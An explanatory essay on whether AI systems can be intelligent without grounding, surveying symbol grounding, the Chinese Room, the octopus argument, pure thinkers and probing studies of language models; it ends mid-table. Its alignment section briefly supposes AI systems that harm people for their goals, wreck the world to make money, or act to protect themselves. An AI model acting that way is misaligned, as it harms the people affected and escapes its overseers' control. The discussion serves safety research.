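# Can an AI system be intelligent without grounding in reality or in other agents?

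## What the question asks

Grounding is whatever connects a system's internal states to the things those states are about. Getting wet, reading weather forecasts and talking with other people all help connect a person's idea of rain to rain. It has long seemed doubtful that computers have this connection. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside an AI program could come to mean anything, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, have revived the problem. They hold conversations, answer examination questions and write software, and the simplest of them are trained only on text.

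People can mean several things when they ask whether a system could be highly intelligent without connections to the world or to other minds. One person may want to know whether a program without eyes or hands could do mathematics. Another may want to know whether a program could outwit everyone it deals with and care about none of them. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. The word "could" is also ambiguous, because people call a thing impossible both when it contradicts itself and when it would take too many resources.

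### Intelligence as capability

For this question, intelligence means capability, the ability to reach goals or solve problems across many kinds of task. This wording is close to that of Legg and Hutter (2007). In *Universal Intelligence*, they collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, identified what the definitions had in common and turned it into a formal measure. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter paper by the same two researchers, does not count the ability to deal with "one fixed and known environment" as intelligence, so a program that plays only chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

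This definition leaves out consciousness, feeling and any likeness to human thought. Legg and Hutter write that they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, provided it performs well. "Levels of AGI" (2023) is a scheme for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the breadth of human ability). According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it also judges systems by what they accomplish, does not require sentience, and treats physical skill as adding to a system's generality but not as necessary for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) omits motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors.

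Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object in *Unsocial Intelligence* that ranking mental tasks above physical ones is a value judgment about which tasks are worth doing. Others have judged differently. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, proposed that a machine should have to enter an average American home and make coffee. The objection is fair, but a definition that includes coffee-making excludes every bodiless system without teaching us anything about minds. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves note, when discussing human-like processes, that definitions are a bad way to settle open empirical questions.

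In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that all of these except prediction need grounding, and conclude that intelligence does too. A reader who would call a sufficiently good predictor intelligent can accept most of their steps and still reject the conclusion. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to different conclusions.

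Capability is not a fully neutral standard either, because a system that cannot act on anything reaches no goals that an observer could record, even if it proves theorems internally. The phrase "or solve problems" can include such a system. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, calls it a pure thinker, meaning a being that thinks and has never had the capacity to sense.

### Grounded, embodied, embedded

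Researchers use "grounding" to mean at least five things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) separate them in *The Vector Grounding Problem* because others often confuse them. Referential grounding links a word to the thing it refers to, such as "Paris" to the city. Sensorimotor grounding links a concept to perception and action, such as football to the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick. Relational grounding links a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". Epistemic grounding links words to stored facts, as when a program consults a database. Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.

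The communicative sense of grounding differs from the others because it needs a second mind. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that language-technology researchers use the term for almost any link from text to data, whereas cognitive scientists mean the process by which two parties establish what they both know. A voice assistant that looks up tomorrow's forecast needs only the link to data. An assistant that hears "fetch the blue coat", asks which of two coats the speaker means, and waits for the answer is building common ground. Being able to look things up does not guarantee that a system will ask such questions when it should. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that language models do less to build common ground than people do and tend to presume it exists. This is a good reason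 to treat grounding in reality and grounding in other agents separately.

The terms "embodied" and "embedded" are also easily confused. An embodied system has a body through which it perceives and acts in physical space, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. An embedded system is part of the world it acts in, so the world can change or destroy its reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such a system with a man playing a video game, who sits safely outside the game and can win it without thinking about himself. Real agents, however, depend on their surroundings for resources and, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, can be spied on, manipulated and damaged.

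A chess program in a data centre has no limbs or eyes, so it isn't embodied, but it is still embedded because a technician can unplug it. Ma and Narayanan argue that computers aren't embodied because the same computation can run on different hardware. Their argument doesn't rule out embeddedness, because whatever hardware runs the computation can still fail.

### Ties to the world and to other minds

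A system can be tied to reality in four ways. The first is through senses, which detect the present state of things, as when someone looks out of a window and sees rain. The second is through records of what people or instruments have set down. Text is the largest store of these, and readers can learn about Lisbon from a guidebook without ever having seen the city. The third is through feedback from its own actions, as when a cook adds salt to soup and then tastes it. The fourth, which is easier to overlook, is through true beliefs about its own situation. A trainee in a flight simulator who sees the dials, has read the manual and feels the controls respond could still wrongly believe that the aircraft is real.

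The line between senses and records is partly a matter of definition. Chalmers finds several strands in the ordinary notion of sensing, including input from outside, sensory experience and picture-like representation. A language model that receives text is sensing if input is enough, but arguably not if sensing requires experience or pictures. Classing text as a record preserves a useful distinction between a system that reads about rain and one with a camera pointed at it.

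A system can also be tied to other agents in three ways. It can learn from them, as a child picks up a language. It can coordinate with them and accept their correction, as two people do when they carry a wardrobe downstairs. And it can give weight to their interests, as a driver does when slowing down at a puddle to avoid splashing a pedestrian. The third tie changes what the system is trying to achieve, while the first two make it better informed or better at joint work. A successful swindler has learned a great deal from people and coordinates with them smoothly, but gives their interests no weight.

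The ties overlap in actual systems. A text-only model is trained without images, sound or bodily experience, but its training data contains a record of the world and is also the work of other minds. When developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, it gets feedback on its actions and correction from others at the same time. It is therefore nearly always hasty to call a whole system "ungrounded".

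### Three ways to lack a tie

A system may never have had the grounding in question, just as someone born without a sense of smell has never smelled coffee and knows its aroma only from what others say about it.

A system may be connected to reality or to other agents during training but not during use. A man who left his home town thirty years ago can still give directions there, but he may send someone across a bridge that has since closed. Similarly, a language model without a search tool may give outdated answers about the news, because its training text stops at some date.

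A system may also have a tie to reality and disregard it. A driver with a working fuel gauge can run out of petrol because she is sure the tank is half full. An AI agent makes the same mistake when it receives an error message and carries on as though the command had worked.

These differences affect what counts as evidence. Chalmers separates the claim that thinking requires having had senses at some time from the stronger claim that it requires senses now. A person who lost every sense in middle age and kept thinking would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one. A system can lack each of the seven ties in three ways, which makes twenty-one different deficits, not counting ties that are merely weak. Applying findings about one deficit to another requires an argument.

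### Three grades of possibility

A system is possible in the weakest sense if its description contains no contradiction, in a stronger sense if natural law allows it, and in the strongest sense if people could build it with methods and resources within reach. Each stronger sense implies the weaker ones, so a single working example would show that the system is possible in all three. A contradiction would rule it out in all three, but a system that is too expensive to build could still be possible in the two weaker senses.

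Critics of behavioural tests use the example of a machine that converses by looking up a prepared reply to everything anyone might say, and so would seem intelligent without being so. Legg and Hutter remark that such a machine is not logically impossible, though the size of its table might make it impossible in practice. A rough count supports this. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>300</sup>, possible conversations of 100 words, while common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10<sup>80</sup>. AIXI, an ideal reward-seeking agent that Hutter defined mathematically, is a different case. Demski and Garrabrant note that its definition is clear but that it is uncomputable, so no computer could run it exactly.

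To rule out an ungrounded intelligence as a contradiction, one would have to show that the meaning of capability requires grounding in reality or in other agents. This is easy if one defines capability to include grounding, but hard otherwise.

Ruling out an intelligent but ungrounded AI system by natural law would require a physical or informational limit. A plausible candidate is that no system can reliably know today's weather in Lima unless some causal chain runs from Lima to the system. This limit is real, but it applies only to reliable knowledge of particular facts about the world. A system could still guess such facts correctly, and the limit has no obvious bearing on its ability to prove theorems.

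To show that an AI system can't practically be intelligent without grounding, one would have to show that every workable method of building AI supplies grounding, or that doing without it costs too much. Such a system could still be possible in theory. Ma and Narayanan, for example, hold that a system could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, but concede that bodily experience may be the only tractable way to get it. Conclusions about what is practical may also change as methods and budgets do. An experiment in which grounding raises a system's scores shows only that grounding is useful, because there may be another way to reach the same scores.

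### Why alignment researchers ask

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and a capable system could fail to do this through error or indifference. A system that mistook a live power grid for a training exercise might competently shut it down. A system with accurate beliefs but no regard for anyone might harm people who stood between it and its goal. Demski and Garrabrant describe a component whose only task is to make money, and whose plans look like money-making but would wreck the world to make more. More grounding is not always safer. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* warns that agents that account for their own vulnerability will choose unintended actions to protect themselves.

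A proof that capability requires ties to reality or to other agents could be reassuring, depending on the kind of tie and the level of capability it covers. If effective planning required true beliefs about one's own situation, a deluded system would tend to fail before it did much damage. If it required regard for others, the most powerful systems would also be considerate. This second possibility conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A proof that capability requires learning from people would offer little reassurance, since a swindler also learns from people. So would a proof that covers only very high levels of capability, because a system may be able to do serious harm long before it reaches them.

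### The main camps

Functionalists hold that intelligence is complex information processing, whatever it runs on and whatever it refers to. Proponents of embodied cognition hold that an intelligent agent must interact with the real world. Haugeland's essay *Mind embodied and embedded* opposes Descartes's picture of a mind that could exist on its own, and treats mind, body and world as so intermingled that the boundaries between them start to blur. Others take a middle position, that a simulated body in a simulated world would be enough. Ma and Narayanan place the AI researcher Yann LeCun in this group, but they themselves think that intelligence requires grounding and does not require a body, real or simulated. Chalmers defends the possibility of thought without senses, though with limits on what such a thinker could grasp. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models already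 have what they need to refer to things in the world.

Some people think general intelligence depends on social learning and institutions as well as on grounded symbols. Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, argues for this view in the preprint *What General Intelligence Requires*, but grants that humans are the only case available for study. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis hold that a mind could understand others perfectly and not care about them at all, while their opponents expect that a deep enough understanding of others leads to caring about them.

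## Whether thought needs senses or a body

Most arguments that a thinking machine needs senses are about meaning. A computer rearranges symbols according to rules, and the symbols seem to mean something only to the people who read them. If so, a machine without senses could print the word "rain" without ever having a thought about rain. Whether such a machine would be bad at any task is a separate question, and the best-known arguments support conclusions about meaning much better than conclusions about capability.

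### The dictionary

Harnad took his problem from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book. Chinese speakers outside pass characters in, and he follows the rules to pass characters back. To the speakers, this is a perfect conversation in Chinese. Harnad called the meaning of the conversation "parasitic" on what the speakers outside know, as quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024).

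Searle wanted to cast doubt on machine thought in general. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad's aim was narrower. He asked how a machine's symbols could have meaning of their own, whether or not the machine understood anything, and he asked this only about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He also thought the problem could be solved.

His example is a learner who knows no language and has only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads her to more entries. Because the dictionary is finite, she must eventually return to a word she has already looked up. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), which analyses dictionaries as networks of words that define one another, concludes that every dictionary is circular at some level, even a miniature one that a single player makes up in a game.

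The argument's two premises are that a symbol-handling program has access only to symbols and the relations between them, and that these relations never settle what any symbol refers to. The second premise is easier to doubt. In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, an ancient Aegean script, from inscriptions alone, though he already knew Greek and what sort of goods a palace keeps lists of. His success shows that a reader can learn a great deal from patterns in text if she already knows a little, but it doesn't show that a reader with no language and no experience could have done the same.

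Harnad's own solution is to ground a basic stock of symbols in the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes two kinds of sensory representation that do this. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what reaches the senses, and categorical representations keep only the features that sort things into kinds. The learner can then build the rest of the language by combining symbols. In Harnad's example, someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from a description. So even on his view, the senses are necessary only for learning the basic symbols.

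Neither thought experiment gives a reason to doubt what a machine can do. Searle stipulates that the man's replies are perfect, and his argument depends on it. Harnad has kept capability separate from understanding. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he denies that ChatGPT understands anything but admits to being surprised by how much it can do.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), used a thought experiment to try to connect a lack of meaning to a lack of ability. Two English-speaking castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from the patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

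The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions, the octopus can only reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in response to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what she means and can't help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey by them. Understanding an expression means working out that intention. They conclude that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn which intention goes with which expression, however much text it is given, because its training data contains only the expressions. They argue likewise that a model trained only on the source code of Java programs would not learn what the programs do when they run, because the code comes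 without inputs and outputs.

The Java example also shows a weakness in the argument. Colleagues pointed out that public Java code contains unit tests, which specify the output a program should produce for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from these if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. But a unit test is itself Java text, and ordinary prose is also full of sentences that explain or correct other sentences. If some text carries information about what other text means, the amount and variety of text may matter after all.

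Bender and Koller's prediction about ability has not held up well. In 2019 they asked GPT-2, an early language model, how to fend off a bear using only sticks, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they retold the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. This doesn't strictly refute Bender and Koller, because their argument covers only models that learn from text alone, and many later models also learned from people's ratings or from images.

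Bender and Koller also discuss translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired sentences. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They infer instead that accurate translation would not require understanding. One could argue the same about any skill that a text-only model acquired. That would protect their claim about meaning, but the claim would then set no limit on what the model could do.

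### The brain in a vat

A different argument is that meaning depends on causes. In *Brains in a vat* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined that all human beings had always been brains in a tank of nutrients, with a computer supplying their experiences. He argued that such brains could not think that they were brains in a vat.

Putnam began with an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and the line is not a picture of him. Putnam took this to show that resemblance is not enough for one thing to represent another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* gives his main premise as a causal constraint, which is that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism*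 applies this to the word "tree". A brain that has always been in a vat has had no contact with real trees, so its word "tree" doesn't refer to them. Its words "brain" and "vat" don't refer to real brains and vats either, so it cannot have the thought that we would express by saying "I am a brain in a vat".

Philosophers dispute whether this defeats scepticism. Kirk Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that Putnam's account and the other assumptions in his argument together imply that we can't know what we mean, and that fixing this problem undermines the argument for the account. The causal constraint can survive these objections, since other philosophers accept it on other grounds, but its implications then depend on which causal connections count as appropriate.

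A language model has a causal connection to trees. People saw trees and wrote about them, developers collected the writing, and training adjusted the model to fit it. Chalmers argues that this kind of chain can be enough for words to refer to things. Most people who talk about Barack Obama have never met him and depend on a chain of other speakers and writers that leads back to him. Chalmers also adapts Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. In his version, two physically identical text-reading systems, one on each planet, would refer to different liquids with the word "water" because their texts trace back to different liquids.

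Putnam himself would probably have disagreed. His chapter discusses a machine that converses well but has no sense organs and is connected to apples only through its programmers' knowledge. Putnam called this connection too weak, partly because the machine would go on talking about apples in the same way if all apples disappeared. The same is true of a language model after training, unless it has some way to receive news. But people can refer to Aristotle even though they would talk about him in the same way whether or not he still existed, so failing to respond to such changes is a poor reason to deny that a machine's words refer to things.

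A brain in a vat would keep almost all of its capabilities. It could prove theorems, plan a holiday inside its simulation and win arguments with its simulated neighbours. If Putnam is right, its "tree" thoughts are not about real trees, but they may still guide it through its own surroundings as well as ours guide us through a wood.

### From symbols to vectors

Harnad directed his argument at programs that use explicit symbols. Language models work on vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the difficulty remains, because a system that only relates numbers to other numbers seems no more connected to the world than one that only relates words to other words. They call this the vector grounding problem.

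They then reject Harnad's solution. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog ties one internal representation to another, and the image itself still has to be about dogs. Even if it is about dogs because it looks like them, someone still has to explain how resemblance produces meaning. A camera is therefore not sufficient for reference. They also hold that it isn't necessary, and say the same of a body.

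Coelho Mollo and Millière think a system needs the right causal history for its internal states to be about the world. They think some language models have one, particularly those tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model towards answers people rate highly. They draw on theories in which a representation's content depends on what it has the function of tracking. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive. Similarly, if raters reward correct answers about Paris, training will preserve the internal states that help the model give those answers, and those states may come to be about Paris. They do not infer that the model understands Paris or has any conception of truth. Their theory is vulnerable if raters reward what sounds right, since the states might then track what people like to hear.

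Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach a less generous verdict. They argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. Their analysis compares two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. For a person in situation *h*, *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable human writing, and *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) is the set that a reader takes from the model's output. The model is sound in that situation when

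*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

which means that it makes no claim human sources would not support. Any claim outside the human set is a hallucination. The human side of their diagram also has an arrow for experience, which runs directly from a person to the world, and the model's side has no such arrow.

The formalism also shows how ambiguity limits what a model can safely say. Suppose two people type "Is it safe to swim at Newport?" and mean different Newports. The model receives identical text from both, so the only claims it can safely make to either are those in both human sets. If one beach is safe and the other isn't, it can't safely answer yes or no. A lifeguard could ask which Newport the swimmer meant, or see where the swimmer was standing. A model that can ask questions has the first of these options too.

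This is a convincing account of where a text-trained model gets its knowledge, and it explains why such a model can repeat its sources' mistakes. It is much less convincing as an account of what the model can't do. Its standard of soundness is human writing, so a true discovery that no human source supported would count as a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues grant that a hallucination in their sense may happen to be true. They and Coelho Mollo and Millière largely agree that the model's connection to the world runs through people, but disagree about whether that borrowed connection can become the model's own. Someone who only wants the right boiling point of ethanol doesn't need to settle that disagreement.

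### Pure thinkers

Chalmers asks whether a being with no inputs at all, not even text, could think. He opposes the view that thought requires senses, which has a long history. Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses, though he made an exception for angels. The same view is the main premise of a common argument that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses. The premise covers every possible thinker, so a single possible being that thinks without ever having had senses would refute it.

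The best-known candidate for a pure thinker, one that has never had senses, comes from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. He described a man created fully formed in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they can't feel each other. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he existed. Chalmers points out that the man does have senses, since he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. He therefore isn't a pure thinker, which would lack even mental imagery.

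Chalmers argues that such a being could do arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It could think about itself, as in "I think, therefore I am". It could also form hypotheses about an outside world, for instance that something causes its thoughts, that another thinker exists, or that certain quantities are related by laws. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science of them and infer something about their causes.

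But it could not fully grasp redness, pain or loudness, or know how to ride a bicycle. It could understand space as a mathematical structure, but not as we experience it when we see a room. It could not think of Obama or water in the ordinary way, because it would have no causal connection to either, though it might think of "whatever has such-and-such features". When Chalmers gives the being text to read and a means of replying, it can think about most of these particular things, but it still cannot fully grasp redness.

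Limits on evidence would restrict a pure thinker's capability more than limits on concepts would. The thinker could write down the correct laws of planetary motion among countless other consistent sets of laws, but it would have no way to tell which set was correct. It could excel at problems that reasoning alone can settle and still be unable to solve almost any others.

#### From conceivable to possible

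Chalmers argues that a pure thinker is possible because we can apparently conceive of one. On his view, whatever we can apparently conceive of is possible unless we find a defeater, a reason to think that the conception is confused or that the inference from conceivability to possibility fails. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can easily imagine water without hydrogen, but if water is H<sub>2</sub>O, such water is impossible. Thinking might also have a hidden nature, an underlying state that depends on the senses. If so, the imagined being would only be doing something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking".

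He replies that our concept of thinking isn't so tied to the human case, and that schminking would in many ways be as good as thinking anyway. The second reply settles the question of capability, because a system that produces a valid proof by schminking has still proved the theorem.

Chalmers also considers several theories that might rule out pure thinkers. He finds it plausible that some concepts are partly sensory, or that some thinking involves the body, tools or the environment. To rule out pure thinkers, the same would have to be true of all thinking, and he finds the evidence for that much weaker. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who argues that human concepts have a sensory basis, allows that AI systems might have concepts without one. Chalmers admits that these quick arguments are far from conclusive.

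If these arguments succeed, they show only that a pure thinker is possible in the weakest sense, that the idea involves no contradiction. They don't show how one could come into existence. Chalmers himself thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think, at least with present medicine. An engineer could write axioms and rules of proof into a machine and then seal it off, but the engineer would have learned the mathematics with the help of eyes and teachers.

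In slides for a debate at New York University, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) argues that language models don't need sensory grounding for thought in general or for good enough performance on cognitive tasks, but that they arguably do for some sorts of understanding. He rejects the question of whether current models understand, answering with the Zen reply "mu". He suggests that current models may behave as if they understand without having the experience of understanding.

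#### Disembodied consciousness

Murray Shanahan, a researcher in cognitive robotics, addresses the experience side of that distinction in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025). He asks whether any conception of consciousness could fit a disembodied AI system, and how time and selfhood would appear to such a system. A language model can take part in thousands of conversations at once and can stop computing between messages, so words like "now" and "I" fit it badly. Shanahan finds that trying to answer these questions stretches the language of consciousness to breaking point.

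This is a reason for caution about attributing an inner life to such systems, but not for expecting them to perform badly. A chess program paused for a week plays just as well when it resumes, regardless of what, if anything, it experienced during the pause. Conversely, designing excellent bridges would not show that a model was conscious. Chalmers imagines his pure thinkers as conscious, but notes that they need not be, as long as an unconscious being can think.

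### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan make the most direct argument that intelligence itself, and not just meaning, depends on grounding. They describe four properties of intelligence and exempt only prediction, because language models already predict text well enough to pass for human in conversation. They argue that motivation needs grounding because an agent with a goal must rank some states above others, and a system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking. Causal understanding needs it because an agent learns what causes what by acting and observing the results. Learning from experience needs it because improvement requires a standard of better and worse.

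Ma and Narayanan argue that a system with all four properties would satisfy each of five published definitions of intelligence. This makes the properties sufficient for intelligence, but their conclusion requires at least one of the grounded properties to be necessary. A car is sufficient for getting to work, and a car needs fuel, but it doesn't follow that nobody can get to work without fuel. They add that prediction alone would satisfy none of the five definitions. This shows that intelligence needs something besides prediction, but that could be, say, skill at deduction rather than a grounded property.

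The premise about motivation also faces counterexamples. A program that searches for the shortest proof of a theorem ranks strings of symbols by length, which depends only on the strings. Ma and Narayanan could answer that the rules of proof are an external environment, since they count programs that master chess and Go as learning in a digital environment. But if any fixed set of rules counts as an external environment, their conclusion is close to the truism that an intelligent system needs something to be right or wrong about. If grounding must involve the actual world, as they suggest by saying that reward must have "real-world utility", the proof-searching program shows that a system can have goals without grounding.

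People learn about many causes second-hand. A doctor who reads the report of a drug trial learns what the drug does without giving it to anyone. Someone had to intervene to find this out, but it didn't have to be the doctor. A system that learned only from such reports would probably be worse at devising its own trials, but this is a weaker claim than Ma and Narayanan's.

Much of their argument relies on their definitions. They define an agent as something that can sense its environment and interact with it continuously, which excludes a pure thinker from the start. They also leave open whether text alone can ground meaning, and say that their argument doesn't depend on the answer. So even if their conclusion is true, it doesn't rule out a capable text-only model.

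The argument that thought doesn't need a body is more persuasive. Its example is a software agent that tries to earn money online by selling code fixes and small programs, tracks which methods pay best, and asks a cooperative human to handle tasks such as identity checks. The agent senses web pages and acts on them without needing limbs of its own, although it relies on the human's body for some tasks.

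One objection is that digital environments are too coarse to stand in for the physical world. Ma and Narayanan reply with the sampling theorem from signal processing, which states that a continuous signal can be reconstructed exactly from separate measurements taken at more than twice its highest frequency. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so a compact disc's 44,100 measurements per second are enough for human ears. The theorem deals with the worry that digital signals must lose detail, but it doesn't show that anyone has recorded the right things, such as how hard a potter presses on wet clay.

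Ma and Narayanan also argue that a system without a body does not need physical intuition, because it can master its own environment without it. This is reasonable for an accountant's assistant, but a system meant to solve many kinds of problems will face some about stacking, pouring and lifting. They suggest it could learn the physics for these from images and sound. They still expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodied systems, because a rich and consistent simulated world is very hard to build.

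## What a system learns about the world from text alone

A text-only model has to learn everything it knows about physics, or about Lisbon, from sentences. During training, it is given a passage with the next word hidden and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct word would have got a slightly higher probability. After many repetitions, the model predicts text well, but researchers have disagreed about what else it acquires. It may have only an enormous list of facts about which words go together, or it may have a world model, an internal representation that mirrors how some part of the world is arranged or how it changes.

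### How prediction can produce a map

Suppose a passage begins "The train from Lisbon arrived in" and the next word is the name of a city. A model could store every such sentence in its training text, but this would be little help with new text, where most sentences have never appeared before. A rough idea of where cities are would help with sentences about trains, borders, weather and time differences. Training favours whatever lowers the prediction error, and one representation that helps with thousands of sentences lowers it more efficiently than thousands of separate entries.

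Word counts alone can contain the information for such a map. Suppose that Lisbon, Madrid and Barcelona are each mentioned in one passage in a thousand. If writers picked cities at random, any two of these names would appear together in one passage in a million. Suppose that Lisbon and Madrid actually appear together 8 times as often as that, as do Madrid and Barcelona, but Lisbon and Barcelona only 4 times as often. Suppose too that, across all the cities in the text, this ratio is 16 for places side by side and halves with every unit of distance. A ratio of 8 then means one unit and a ratio of 4 means two, so Madrid must lie halfway along a straight line between the other two cities. The real distances are about 500, 500 and 1,000 kilometres. The counts don't determine how many kilometres make a unit, or which end of the line is west.

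Real text is less tidy, because people mention London with New York more often than with many towns nearby. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what happens when distance dominates. They start from a quantity that is approximately

log(*P*<sub>ij</sub> / (*P*<sub>i</sub>*P*<sub>j</sub>)),

where *P*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and *P*<sub>i</sub> and *P*<sub>j</sub> are the probabilities of each word. The fraction inside the logarithm is the ratio from the example. Simple word-embedding models learn one vector for each word from these ratios alone. Karkada and colleagues proved that if the ratio depends only on distance, and the words are evenly spaced, the numbers in the vectors rise and fall like waves across the map. The longest waves are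 the strongest. A long wave is high on one side of the map and low on the other, which makes position easy to recover from the vectors. The names of the 48 contiguous US states showed similar long waves, both in word embeddings and in a large language model, although the proof covers only the embeddings.

The map doesn't depend on sentences that name two places together. Karkada and colleagues took word statistics from Wikipedia and removed all information about which months appear together. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in calendar order, because other words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". They expect the same to hold for geography, so a model might place Lisbon and Madrid correctly even if no passage mentioned both.

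### Reading a map with a probe

To find out whether a language model contains such a map, researchers use a probe. When the model reads a name, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. The largest version of Llama-2, a language model released by Meta, produces 8,192 of them per layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

latitude ≈ *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n</sub>.

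Researchers choose the weights that work best for places whose latitude they know, then test the probe on other places. They prefer a simple formula because a more complicated one could itself do much of the computation needed to estimate latitude. The usual score is *R*<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 if every estimate is right and 0 if the estimates are no better than always guessing the average latitude.

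A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A botanist can read past rainfall from a tree's rings, though the tree does nothing with that record. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the representation and check whether the output changes as expected.

### A board that the model never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The model received only the names of the squares where players had placed discs, such as "E3", with no board, rules or mention of flipping.

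The model's top choice for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. Memorizing games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, and with it a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Linear probes of Othello-GPT's activations had error rates of at least 20% when identifying the colour of the disc on each square. More flexible nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe's output changed to a different disc on one square, and tested whether the model predicted the legal moves for the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the intervention had had no effect.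 The method worked equally well for positions that could never arise in a real game. Othello-GPT therefore had a representation of the board and used it to predict moves.

The failure of the linear probes depended on how the researchers had labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same model but labelled discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both sides, so the relevant fact at each turn is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reports that a linear probe with these labels is 99% accurate. Garg also calculated that noting who placed each disc and ignoring flips would give 81% accuracy with these labels. With black and white labels, the same method gave 80%, but the linear probe reached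 only 74%. So a linear probe reveals the effect of flips only with the "mine" and "theirs" labels.

Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves determine the board completely. No collection of sentences determines the state of Portugal.

### Places, dates and spelling

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2 models represent where and when real things are located. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world, along with places in the United States and New York City, historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the models' activations. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and nonlinear probes were hardly any better than linear ones.

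However, a name can reveal its location. The American data included "Iowa's Dallas County", which a reader can place in Iowa without having heard of the county. Garg measured this effect by predicting the same coordinates and dates from short runs of letters, without a language model. For places around the world, predictions from spelling alone scored 0.61, and the probe on the largest model scored 0.91. The probe gained 0.30 of a possible 0.39, or 77%.

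| Names | Probe on largest Llama-2 (*R*<sup>2</sup>) | Spelling alone (*R*<sup>2</sup>) | Share of remaining room gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.91 | 0.61 | 77% |
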